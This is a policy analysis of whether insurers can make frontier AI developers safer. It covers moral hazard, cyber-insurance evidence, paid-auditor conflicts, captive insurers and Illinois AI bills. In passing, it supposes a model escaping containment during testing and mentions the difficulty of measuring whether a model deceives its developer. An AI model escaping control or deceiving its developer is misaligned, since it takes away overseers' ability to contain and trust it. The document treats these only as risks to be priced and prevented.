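An insurer that must pay for a developer's accidents has a reason to prevent them. But insurance also gives the developer less reason to be careful, a problem called moral hazard, so it makes the developer safer only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the developer's loss of care. Legal scholars call the hope that insurers will make their clients safer "regulation by insurance", and they disagree about how often it works.

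### How insurers try to reduce losses

An insurer has several ways to influence a customer, most of which Trout illustrates with examples from other industries:

- It can charge less for safer behaviour, as car insurers do when drivers let a device record how they drive.
- It can refuse to cover a customer it considers too dangerous.
- It can make cover conditional on a precaution. Cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity besides a password.
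- It can inspect the customer before selling the policy and while the policy runs.
- It can pay for safety research. Car insurers fund crash tests and publish the ratings.
- It can lobby for stricter rules, as car insurers did for compulsory airbags.

An insurer that has sold a policy at a fixed price saves money whenever it prevents an accident, even though it would have no business if products were harmless. Lower losses also let it cut prices and win customers, and large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety advice. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, in an article published by the Cato Institute, argue that government regulators usually have no better information than anyone else and are not paid for performance.

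### When insurance reduces harm overall

The first question in Trout's framework is whether something already makes companies take too little care. If nothing does, insurance cannot improve on the care they take, and may reduce it. The second is whether insurers are able and willing to correct the problem.

The running example shows why both steps matter. A $20 billion accident has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, and $15 million of precautions would halve that chance. An insurer could sell $10 billion of cover to either of two developers, one with $10 billion of assets and the other with $130 billion, about what Anthropic held in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. The table shows how much the precautions would save each developer per year.

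| Developer's assets | No insurance | Cover at a flat premium | Cover at a premium that tracks risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| $130 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $20 million |

A developer takes the precautions only if they save it more than $15 million. A premium that tracks risk therefore makes the smaller developer safer and leaves the richer one as careful as it was without insurance. A flat premium leads the richer one to skip the precautions. An insurer charging a flat premium could still get a developer to take the precautions by making them a condition of cover, if the developer needed the cover and the insurer could check that it had complied.

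A developer may take too little care even when it could pay for the harm it causes. Besides the race for market share and founders' overconfidence, Trout points out that rivals can copy safety research for free, which gives each company less reason to fund it. A disaster at one company would also damage the whole industry's reputation, so each company would like the others to pay for preventing it. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, such as the victims of an engineered virus, because they can't respond to an unsafe product by taking their business elsewhere, as customers can.

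How much of this an insurer can correct depends on four things in Trout's framework:

- **The policyholder.** Insurers work harder on a few large companies than on many small ones, because each inspection protects more money. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention.
- **The risk.** Insurers struggle with crime, with fast-changing technology and with harm that appears decades later, as it did with asbestos. They do worst with dangers they have not thought of. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well, while many property insurers had not and lost heavily.
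- **The insurer.** Specialists and mutuals have the best records.
- **The market.** An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can now offer a lower price. An insurer with no rivals keeps the benefit.

Trout concludes that insurance could make frontier developers considerably safer but probably will not by default, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the richest developers would use their own captive insurers. He therefore wants to require developers to buy cover from outside insurers. His framework gives the direction of each effect, but he does not estimate its size, so the framework cannot show whether an insurer's inspections would outweigh the moral hazard at any particular developer.

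### The evidence from cyber insurance

*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurers will mostly fail to make AI safer, because they have mostly failed to make computer networks safer.

Cyber insurers began with little data. State laws required companies to report breaches of personal data, but companies could keep most other attacks secret. Early policies therefore covered little besides data breaches. When insurers expanded their coverage, attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

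Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, which often missed how a company had set up its defences. Closer inspection would have annoyed customers, who could go to a less demanding insurer. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue or industry, so better security earned little or no discount. If an AI insurer did the same, the flat-premium column of the table would apply to developers.

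Requiring particular precautions was not an easy solution for cyber insurers, because they often did not know which ones worked. They should have been able to learn this from their claims records, but the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept the details out of those records for fear that victims would use them in court. This reduced what the insurer might have to pay but did not make the next attack less likely. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave similarly, and see even less agreement about which AI safeguards work.

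Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz object more generally that a retention is simply an absence of insurance. On this view, an insurer that leaves a developer with a $1 billion retention preserves the developer's existing incentive to prevent the first $1 billion of harm, but doesn't make the developer any safer. Trout replies that even a small retention can have a large effect on behaviour. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses.

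Trout reads the cyber record more favourably. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet American cyber insurers' losses that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. Only about 5% of insurers writing the largest and most complex policies paid out more than they collected between 2015 and 2017. Trout blames the later surge in losses on the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic can be only part of the explanation if Schwarcz and Wolff are right that ransomware claims were already surging in 2019.

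Profits are also weak evidence of safety, because an insurer can make money by charging everyone enough and excluding the worst losses, even if no customer becomes more careful. Trout acknowledges that the figures are a poor measure of how well insurers price the risk of individual companies.

The recent changes in cyber insurance described in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) are more relevant. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic precautions to require. Trout adds that even a crude premium based on a developer's size would rise as the developer deployed its models more widely, so it could discourage reckless expansion. However, the premium would not fall if the developer took the $15 million precautions, because those reduce the risk without reducing the developer's size.

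### Industries that became safer

Supporters of regulation by insurance have a longer list of successes, but in most of them something else changed at the same time.

Weil credits insurers with building the inspection system that made steam boilers safer, though he gives no accident figures. The insurers employed engineers to inspect boilers and could withdraw cover from a dangerous plant. States later passed inspection laws and engineers agreed on a national construction code, so insurers were not responsible for all of the improvement.

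Electrical testing also began with insurers, who in 1894 backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) because faulty wiring was burning down buildings they covered. This is good evidence that insurers will pay for research into a new technology, but it doesn't show how many fires the testing prevented, since wiring rules and equipment were also improving.

Anaesthesia has a better-documented link between claims and precautions. In the 1980s, American anaesthetists studied malpractice claims from insurers' files and found that undetected breathing problems had caused many of the worst injuries. The profession then adopted standards for monitoring patients during surgery. Serious accidents became rarer, but hospitals were also buying new devices that measured oxygen in the blood. Doctors led much of the work. Insurers mainly contributed their record of past injuries, and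 no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

The most impressive figures come from whole industries. Trout reports that workplace injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, after states made employers responsible for injuries and insurers sent in safety engineers. Deaths per mile driven fell by 90% over the 20th century, helped by insurers' crash tests. But factories also got better machines during those years, and drivers got seat belts, safer roads and better emergency care.

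Studies that compare similar people or businesses can isolate the insurer's effect more clearly. Trout cites one in which drivers who agreed to let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. He also cites Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White, who found that leaks from underground fuel tanks fell by more than 20% after a state closed its public clean-up fund and owners had to buy private insurance, whose premiums depended on the tanks' condition.

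Other studies found the opposite effect. One found strong evidence that car insurance made drivers less careful, and some research on frequent, minor pollution found that insurance increased it. Most of the safety improvements involved risks that an insurer could observe cheaply, such as hard braking or an old tank. An AI insurer can observe whether a developer guards its model weights, the files that someone would need to copy the model. Measuring how likely the model is to deceive its developer would be much harder.

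### Insurers and paid auditors

Even an imperfect insurer may be better than the alternatives. Several laws and bills would rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to assess developers' safety practices. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would require the largest developers to hire one. Weil objects that the developer would usually choose and pay its own assessor. A strict IVO could lose the contract to a lenient one, just as credit-rating agencies competed to approve risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

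A government could revoke the licences of lenient IVOs, but to spot them it would need experts able to check their judgments. Weil points out that governments are turning to IVOs because they lack such experts.

An insurer has more to lose than an IVO from wrongly approving a dangerous model. Suppose a developer pays an IVO $5 million a year. If the IVO approved a model that then caused an accident, it might lose its licence and its future fees. An insurer that made the same mistake on a $5 billion policy would lose up to $5 billion. The insurer could still hire the IVO's experts, who would then be working for a company that wanted an accurate answer.

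UL's later history is a possible counterexample, because manufacturers now pay for its tests and people still trust the results. Weil replies that the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might burn, so they demand honest testing. But someone whose hospital is attacked with the help of an AI model may never have bought anything from the developer.

Weil's comparison assumes that insurers learn from their mistakes, but that could take a very long time when disasters are rare. If an insurer charged half the right price to cover an accident with a 0.2% yearly chance, it would still have a 98% chance of going ten years without a claim, and its managers could collect bonuses throughout. Insurers also compete for customers, and Schwarcz and Wolff found that this made cyber insurers reluctant to inspect closely. An insurer still has a better incentive than a paid auditor, but competition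 can weaken the incentives of both.

### Losses beyond the insurer's capital

A more basic limit, which Weil himself identifies, is that an insurer can lose only the money it has, so for a large enough catastrophe it is as judgment-proof as the developer.

Suppose an insurer with $5 billion sells the $10 billion developer a policy with no limit. The table compares a $20 billion accident with a $200 billion one, each with a 0.2% chance of happening in a given year.

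| | $20 billion accident | $200 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly harm to society | $40 million | $400 million |
| Most the insurer can lose | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Insurer's expected yearly loss | $10 million | $10 million |
| Share of the harm that developer and insurer can pay | 75% | 7.5% |

The second accident is ten times as bad, but a premium equal to the insurer's expected loss would be $10 million in both cases. If better containment turned the $200 billion accident into the $20 billion one, society's expected loss would fall by $360 million a year, but the insurer's would not change. The insurer would therefore have no reason to offer a discount for better containment.

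In practice, an insurer would set a limit of $5 billion or less. The limit would help keep it solvent, but the premium would still not reflect harm above that amount. Ten insurers with limits of $5 billion each could together cover the whole $20 billion accident, but only a quarter of the $200 billion one.

Trout is more optimistic about catastrophes. He argues that the threat of ruin makes insurers especially careful, and that regulators add pressure by intervening when an insurer's capital runs low. This gives the insurer in the example a good reason to prevent both accidents, but no extra reason to prevent the larger one, because either would bankrupt it.

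Weil answers that many precautions, such as protecting a model from theft and watching what AI agents do, should reduce ordinary claims as well as catastrophes. He cites a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in which weakened safeguards and failed containment played a part. But some precautions would do little to reduce ordinary claims. Screening a model's answers for help with biological weapons might prevent a pandemic, but it wouldn't do much about the copyright suits and software faults that insurers ordinarily cover. Weil therefore wants the government to monitor the risks that premiums leave out.

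### Punitive damages after a near miss

In an essay for Noema, Weil also argues that courts should award punitive damages, which are damages on top of compensation for victims' losses, after a near miss. They would be set high enough to reflect the catastrophe that the developer risked. Compensation after a real catastrophe would come too late, because the developer would be bankrupt.

Suppose a model escapes during testing and does $50 million of damage before staff shut it down. Suppose also that experts estimate one such escape in 100 would cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer and its insurer could pay $15 billion of that, leaving $185 billion unpaid. To make developers bear the expected cost of the unpaid part, a court would have to add about $1.9 billion to the $50 million after each near miss. The $10 billion developer could afford this, and would have a strong reason to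 prevent the next escape.

A court would have little evidence for choosing between an estimate of one in 100 and one in 1,000. If the true figure were one in 1,000, the right award would be about $185 million. The award would also be nearly 40 times the actual damage, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Developers would also have a new reason to hide near misses, so the proposal would work best alongside a duty to report them. In states that do not let companies insure against punitive damages, the developer would bear the full penalty, but its insurer would have no reason to help prevent it.

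### Why insurance depends on liability

Both the insurer's vigilance and the punitive damages depend on the developer being legally liable. If the developer is not liable, its liability insurer has no damages to pay. The Institute for Law & AI made this point in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which had suggested that insurance could work by itself.

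An Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have removed much of this liability. A developer that qualified for protection would have been liable for "critical harms" only if it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defined critical harms as those that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The model also had to contribute to the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. To qualify, the developer generally had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, and to have followed the protocol before releasing the model.

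Suppose the $20 billion accident in the running example was a biological attack, and the developer had carelessly skipped the $15 million precautions. If it had met the bill's conditions and a court found it negligent but not reckless, it would owe nothing. The precautions, which would save it $10 million a year in damages without the bill, would then save it nothing. Its insurer would owe nothing either, and would have no reason to inspect the model or charge for the risk. Yet the developer could be liable for all the damage if the same carelessness led to an attack that injured 50 people and did $900 million of damage, so the bill would remove the incentive to take care where the harm is greatest.

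OpenAI testified in favour of the bill and Anthropic opposed it, according to PPC Land (2026). In April its sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, said the final version was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping liability relief. In May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield and had backed the bill for other reasons, according to Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026).

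SB 3444 has not become law. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and BillTrack50 still showed this as the last action in mid-July. Unless lawmakers pass it first, the bill will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

Illinois instead adopted SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and hire outside auditors to check that they follow it. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million, but the law gives private citizens no new right to sue (Schweikert, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, 2026). Victims would presumably have to sue under ordinary liability law. A $3 million penalty is too small to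 give a developer with $10 billion a financial reason to spend $15 million on precautions, so any strong financial incentive would still have to come from those lawsuits and from the insurers that might have to pay for them.

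## Conflicts of interest between a developer and a connected insurer

An insurer tries to prevent a developer's accidents because it stands to lose money on them. A connected insurer has ties to the developer through ownership, investment, staff or other business. Those ties can give it a reason to be lenient with the developer, or cause it to run short of money when the developer does.

A conflict of interest arises when someone whose job is to protect one party also has a reason to favour another, whether or not they act on it. A developer's connection to its insurer is therefore a reason to check the insurer's decisions, but not proof that they are biased.

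### Types of connection

| Connection | Decisions it can bend | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|
| The developer owns the whole insurer | Reserves, disclosure to the regulator, claims after the parent fails | Victims |
| One parent controls both companies | Price, and which company holds the group's cash | Victims, and outside shareholders of either company |
| The developer's group owns part of the insurer | Price, dividends, claims | The insurer's other owners |
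| The developer belongs to a mutual | Inspection standards, how members split the cost | Careful members, victims |
| The same investors back both companies | Price, inspection | Owners who hold only one of the two, victims |
| The insurer's staff used to work for the developer | Inspection | The insurer's owners, victims |
| The insurer owns the developer's shares | Inspection, and the insurer's ability to pay | Victims, the insurer's other policyholders |
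| The insurer depends on the developer's models | Claims, cancellation, lawsuits against the developer | The insurer's owners and other policyholders |
| The developer pays the broker or safety assessor | Disclosure to the insurer, inspection | The insurer, victims |

Some of these connections are much stronger than others. An index fund might own shares in both Alphabet and a large insurer, but it has thousands of other holdings and no say over individual policies. A founder who had most of their wealth in a developer and sat on its insurer's board would have far more to gain from favoring the developer, and more influence over the insurer's decisions.

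Former employees are harder to judge. They may trust their old colleagues too readily, still own the developer's shares or hope to return. But they may also know where the developer cuts corners.

An insurer that uses a developer's model to handle claims could lose access to it in a dispute with the developer. If an accident forced the developer to switch the model off, the insurer would lose its claims software just as claims from the accident arrived.

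A developer's broker is supposed to act for the developer, so insurers expect it to present the risk favourably. A safety assessor's conflict of interest can do more damage because insurers and regulators may treat its report as neutral.

### Part ownership and the price of cover

Suppose a developer's group owns 60% of an insurer, and the insurer charges the developer $10 million less than a fair premium. The developer saves $10 million and the insurer loses the same amount, of which the group bears 60%, or $6 million. The group therefore gains $4 million at the expense of the investors who own the other 40%.

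If an insurer undercharges a developer by *u*, someone who owns a share *d* of the developer and a share *i* of the insurer gains (*d* − *i*)*u*. A parent with 90% of the developer and 60% of the insurer would gain $3 million from a $10 million undercharge. A parent with half of the developer and all of the insurer would lose $5 million, so it would prefer the insurer to charge too much. An investor with 5% of each would neither gain nor lose.

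If a group owned all of a developer and 60% of its insurer, and the insurer paid the developer a $100 million claim that the policy excluded, the group would gain $40 million.

Undercharging can also affect safety. In the running example, $15 million of precautions would halve the 0.2% yearly chance of a $20 billion accident. A fair premium for $10 billion of cover would therefore be $20 million without the precautions and $10 million with them. If the insurer undercharges by $10 million, a developer that skips the precautions pays only what would be fair for one that takes them.

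The table shows what happens if the insurer charges $10 million whether or not the developer takes the precautions. It assumes that the developer has $10 billion and the insurer has a separate $10 billion. The precautions save the developer $10 million in expected damages. They also save the insurer $10 million in expected claims, and the group receives its share of the insurer's saving.

| Group's share of the insurer | Group's gain from the undercharge | Group's yearly saving from precautions | Worth $15 million? |
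|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $8 million | $12 million | No |
| 60% | $4 million | $16 million | Yes |
| 100% | $0 | $20 million | Yes |

If the group owns 60% of the insurer, the other owners lose money, but the group still has a reason to take the precautions because it would bear most of the insurer's losses. With a 20% stake, it would skip them. It might still control the price if its 20% carried most of the votes, or if it was the insurer's largest customer. A small stake with a lot of control is therefore more dangerous to the public than a large stake.

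Investors who expected this would pay less for their shares in the insurer or insist on approving its contracts with the developer, but victims can't protect themselves in either way.

### Full ownership and thin funding

When the developer's group owns 100% of the insurer, the premium only moves money within the group. Leaving tax aside, the group gains nothing by setting the premium too low, but it can gain by giving the insurer too little capital.

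Suppose a captive sells its parent a $1 billion policy. It could hold $1 billion in government bonds, or it could hold $100 million and rely on the parent's promise to supply the other $900 million if needed. If investors want 2% a year for money held in reserve, the second arrangement saves the group $18 million a year, over four times what it gained by undercharging at 60%.

Victims might not notice the difference while the parent could still pay. If the parent had already spent its money, its promise would be worthless, and victims would collect $100 million from the captive instead of $1 billion. The parent's bankruptcy could also affect how the captive handled claims, because any money it did not pay to victims would eventually go to the parent's other creditors.

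The best evidence that companies use affiliated insurers to hold less capital comes from American life insurance. In *Shadow Insurance*, Koijen and Yogo (2013) studied reinsurance contracts in insurers' annual filings from 2002 to 2012. New rules had forced life insurers to hold more money against some policies, while new state laws let them set up captives, which are insurers within the same group, with looser requirements. Life insurers could then transfer their obligations to these captives.

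Koijen and Yogo defined a "shadow reinsurer" as one that belonged to the same group as the insurer, had no rating from AM Best, and did not have to meet the reporting and capital rules of the insurer's home state. The amounts these reinsurers owed grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012, more than life insurers had passed to all unrelated reinsurers. Only 78 of the 521 insurers in the 2012 sample used shadow reinsurers, but they had about half the market. On average, they passed 25 cents of every dollar they insured to shadow reinsurers, up from 2 cents in 2002.

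These contracts moved obligations between companies in the same group without bringing in outside money. In 2012, the main company in the MetLife group passed on $39.1 billion of obligations, nearly three times its own capital, but the group as a whole passed only $5.7 billion to outsiders.

Most captives keep their accounts confidential, so Koijen and Yogo could not measure directly how well funded they were. They cite two partial views:

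- New York's financial regulator examined captives' private accounts and found widespread use of weak funding, such as parental guarantees and letters of credit that the parent had itself guaranteed.
- Iowa published the accounts of eight captives. Under the stricter rules for ordinary insurers, six of them would have owed significantly more than they owned. The eight together would have been $2.7 billion short in 2014.

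Koijen and Yogo then estimated the risk, assuming that captives had no capital under the stricter rules and that the policies passed to them were as risky as those the insurers kept. On those assumptions, the average insurer using shadow reinsurance was 3.5 times as likely to default within ten years as its published figures implied. The expected loss to the industry was $14.4 billion, about a quarter of what the state funds that protect policyholders could pay.

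The 3.5 figure depends on its assumptions. Some of the stricter reserves may have been unnecessary, in which case a captive could fail the Iowa test and still be able to pay its claims. Customers also benefited. Koijen and Yogo estimate that without these arrangements, the average insurer using them would have charged about 10% more and the life insurance market would have been 7% smaller. They could not determine whether the captives mainly avoided excessive rules or mainly added risk.

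An AI developer's captive would be riskier than a life insurer's in two ways. Life insurers can predict fairly well how many customers will die each year, whereas a developer's captive might face no claims for decades and then one for its entire limit. And if a life insurer's captive fails, customers can still claim against the company that sold them the policy. If a developer's captive failed, victims of an AI accident might only be able to claim against the developer, which might already be bankrupt.

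The state that licenses a captive may not be strict about its funding. Koijen and Yogo point out that states compete for captives because they bring jobs and tax revenue, while the cost of a failure falls largely outside the state. For example, if a Vermont captive could not pay for an accident in California, few of the victims would be in Vermont.

### Insurers that own the developer's shares

An insurer can also invest in the developer it insures. Suppose an insurer has $6 billion and has sold the developer $5 billion of cover. A $20 billion accident bankrupts the developer and makes its shares worthless.

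| | Insurer holds only Treasury bills | Insurer holds $2 billion of the developer's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Assets before the accident | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Assets after the accident | $6 billion | $4 billion |
| Claim under the policy | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Surplus or shortfall | $1 billion surplus | $1 billion shortfall |

The two insurers look equally strong until the accident, when the second loses a third of its assets just as it needs them most. The victims might have to share the remaining $4 billion with the insurer's other customers, including people with ordinary claims for fires and car crashes.

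Selling the developer's shares and buying a rival's would help less than it seems, because a serious accident could also lower the share prices of other AI companies, chipmakers and data centre owners. To be able to pay for AI accidents, an insurer should back those policies with assets that have little exposure to AI.

The shares also change what the insurer wants the developer to do, because they can add more to its reasons for speed than to its reasons for caution. If the insurer held only Treasury bills, halving the 0.2% chance of an accident would save it an expected $5 million a year. With the shares, an accident would wipe out all $6 billion, so halving the chance would save it $6 million, which is $1 million more. But if the insurer demanded a delay for further tests, and the delay kept the developer's share price from rising by 1%, the insurer would miss a $20 million gain.

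Berkshire Hathaway, which owns the car insurer GEICO and several reinsurers, reported holding about $4.3 billion of shares in Alphabet, the parent of the frontier developer Google DeepMind, at the end of September 2025. The filing does not show whether any Berkshire company insures Google. The shares were a tiny part of Berkshire's assets, so losing their full value could not make it insolvent. A specialist AI insurer with a third of its money invested in one customer would be in much more danger.

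### Assessors that the developer pays

A developer may be able to influence an insurer without owning it, by choosing and paying the assessor whose report the insurer relies on. Weil cites the precedent of credit-rating agencies, which banks paid to rate mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis.

Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. That figure does not show how much of the error came from the rating agencies' conflict of interest, because house prices fell further than most forecasters had expected, including many the banks were not paying.

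Two 2011 studies get closer to the effect of the conflict. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, summarise both:

- Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency. The surveillance team, which monitored existing ratings, judged complex debt securities more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side. The gap between the teams' accuracy predicted later downgrades.
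- Strobl and Xia compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. Companies paid one agency for their own ratings, while investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Both comparisons are consistent with payment influencing the ratings. However, the teams and payment methods were not randomly assigned, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

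Duflo and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator. To deter cheating, the state barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could revoke a firm's certificate for inaccurate reports. Even so, factories often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that auditors were inventing some of the readings.

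The trial covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions over two years. Half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers and the regulator changed four things for the other half:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- They sent independent technicians, without warning, to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
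- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

The researchers also had technicians repeat measurements at some of the factories under the old system. For smoke particles, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the technicians found 59%. Across all the pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as legal.

The new system made these false reports about 80% less likely. It also reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties once the regulator could trust the reports. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, so the false reports probably weren't just a result of the old system attracting dishonest people.

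The trial introduced all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Choosing auditors at random might achieve little if nobody repeated their measurements. The trial also changed how auditors were selected and paid, but not who owned them, so it is more relevant to an assessor hired by a developer than to the developer's captive insurer.

Smoke is also easier to measure than the chance of an AI catastrophe. A second technician can test the same chimney a week later, but nobody can check an estimate of 0.2% by repeating a measurement. Some parts of an AI assessment can be repeated, though. For example, an independent team could rerun a test of whether a model gives useful help with biological weapons. Random checks could make assessors report those results more honestly, even if the overall probability remained guesswork.

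### Benefits of a connection

An insurer with no links to any developer would avoid these conflicts but might understand very little about frontier AI. A former employee of a developer knows how companies test models, which safeguards staff tend to bypass, and what companies leave out of reassuring answers.

Connections can also give an insurer access to information that a developer might refuse to show an outsider. A captive's staff, for example, could study unreleased models and internal reports of near misses. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers partner with AI model suppliers so they can track how customers use the models and monitor safeguards. This could help insurers measure their accumulation risk, but they would then rely on the supplier for evidence that might show the supplier was at fault.

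A developer may also be more candid with an insurer it trusts. Engineers have a reason not to write a bad report if they expect it to double the premium. A captive may hear about more problems because it is unlikely to punish the developer for them, but this only helps if somebody fixes them.

There is no comparable measurement of how much these benefits reduce accidents. The benefits mostly come from sharing people and information, while the worst conflicts come from control over the insurer's price and capital. A developer could therefore provide most of them by lending the insurer engineers or giving it access to test results, without owning any part of the insurer.

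### Documented links in AI insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, has the best-documented links to frontier developers. It certifies AI agents against its own standard, AIUC-1, and arranges insurance for them. According to Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, its links include the following:

- Rune Kvist, a co-founder and the chief executive, joined Anthropic in 2022 as its first product and sales hire.
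- Rajiv Dattani, another co-founder, was chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.
- Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, invested in AIUC's first funding round.
- Nat Friedman led that round through his investment firm, NFDG, in June 2025, shortly before he joined Meta's superintelligence laboratory.

Friedman's firm supplied $10 million of the $15 million, according to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?*. Mann, two investment firms and other individuals supplied the remaining $5 million, so Mann invested less than $5 million. AIUC's ownership may have changed since. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the company had raised $40 million, but did not name the investors.

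Anthropic's deputy head of information security also helps shape the AIUC-1 standard, as Dattani said in a November 2025 interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*. Security and risk managers from companies such as JPMorgan Chase help shape it too. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, told listeners that he had invested in AIUC.

These links do not mean that Anthropic owns AIUC. AIUC's customers are mainly companies that build agents, including Cognition and Intercom, and none of these accounts describes it as insuring Anthropic. The accounts also contain no evidence that the links have influenced a certificate, price or claim.

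A conflict could still arise indirectly. If an agent built on an Anthropic model caused a loss, the insurer that paid the claim might want to recover the money from Anthropic. A standard could also favour safeguards that one developer already offers over those of its rivals. In either case, AIUC would need to show that people with a stake in Anthropic had not made the decision.

Other insurers carry the losses on AIUC's policies. Dattani said AIUC would become a managing general agent, a company that designs and sells policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers would tie AIUC's pay to their profit on the policies, so it would earn much less after large losses. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* gives the maximum cover as $50 million. If a policy paid out in full, the insurers would lose $50 million, and AIUC would lose income and perhaps its partnerships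 with them.

Kvist says AI needs independent judges, and compares them to Standard & Poor's, the rating agency investors consult about Goldman Sachs's bonds. The example is awkward because companies usually pay Standard & Poor's to rate their own bonds, just as they pay AIUC to certify their agents. Kvist answers in The Cognitive Revolution that the rating agencies risked only their reputations, whereas AIUC loses money if it certifies dangerous agents and they cause insured losses.

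Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* gives reasons for caution about the certification. AIUC writes the standard, conducts the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also accredits the outside auditors who collect the rest of the evidence. The applicant chooses its auditor and decides which of its agents to submit. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that combining these roles creates a conflict at every step.

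Tying AIUC's pay to its partners' profits improves on the ratings model, but the strength of the incentive depends on figures that AIUC has not given in these accounts. Labenz suggested that certification costs between five and six figures a year, and Kvist called that range broadly correct. If AIUC's share of the insurance profits were small compared with those fees, it could still gain by certifying a doubtful agent. The incentive is also weaker for rare disasters, as it is for any insurer.

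Armilla, like AIUC, combines assessment with insurance. It tests AI models, and the Lloyd's profile *Armilla AI* describes it as a coverholder, meaning that insurers at Lloyd's have authorised it to sell policies for them. In both cases, the company that judges the risk is separate from the insurers that bear most of the loss.

Developers and insurers also have ties to research on AI insurance. One Anthropic employee, one OpenAI employee, and staff of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon contributed to Trout and colleagues' report, which lists their affiliations. According to a note on Trout's 2026 article, he finished the research before joining AIUC, which did not fund it.

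Less is public about the insurers behind the new policies. When the voice AI company ElevenLabs announced cover for its agents after an AIUC-1 certification, it credited only "leading insurers", according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Coverager's report on AIUC does not name its insurers either. Without their names, outsiders cannot check whether the insurers also own shares in the developers whose models might cause claims.

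## How existing law treats affiliated insurers and self-insurance

Parts of American insurance law, though not written with frontier developers in mind, address the conflicts of interest that arise when an insurer is affiliated with the company it insures. Ordinary insurers must report their dealings with affiliates and justify the terms, but most captives follow fewer rules. Separate laws govern when a company in a dangerous industry may rely on its own money, or its parent's, to show that it could pay for the harm it might cause.

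### Holding-company rules for ordinary insurers

US states regulate insurance, often by adapting model laws from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents their regulators. Every state has adopted some form of NAIC's *Insurance Holding Company System Regulatory Act* (2021), according to Mondaq. The act covers insurers that belong to a group of affiliated companies, and it presumes that anyone with at least 10% of a company's voting shares controls it. The shareholder can rebut this presumption, and a regulator can find control below 10%.

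Suppose an insurer has $10 billion of assets and $4 billion of surplus, meaning assets minus liabilities, and belongs to the same group as an AI developer. Under the model act:

- The insurer must register every year, name every company in the group, and report its loans, reinsurance contracts, dividends and other dealings with them. It can generally leave out loans and investments of up to 0.5% of its assets, or $50 million.
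- Its dealings with affiliates must be on "fair and reasonable" terms.
- It must give the regulator 30 days' notice before lending an affiliate $300 million or more, which is 3% of its assets. The regulator can forbid the loan. Large reinsurance contracts and all management contracts also need notice, and the insurer may not split a deal to stay below a threshold.
- It must give the same notice before paying an unusually large dividend. In this case that means any dividend that takes the year's total above $400 million, or above the insurer's net income if that is lower.

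Regulators keep most of these filings confidential, so victims could not check them.

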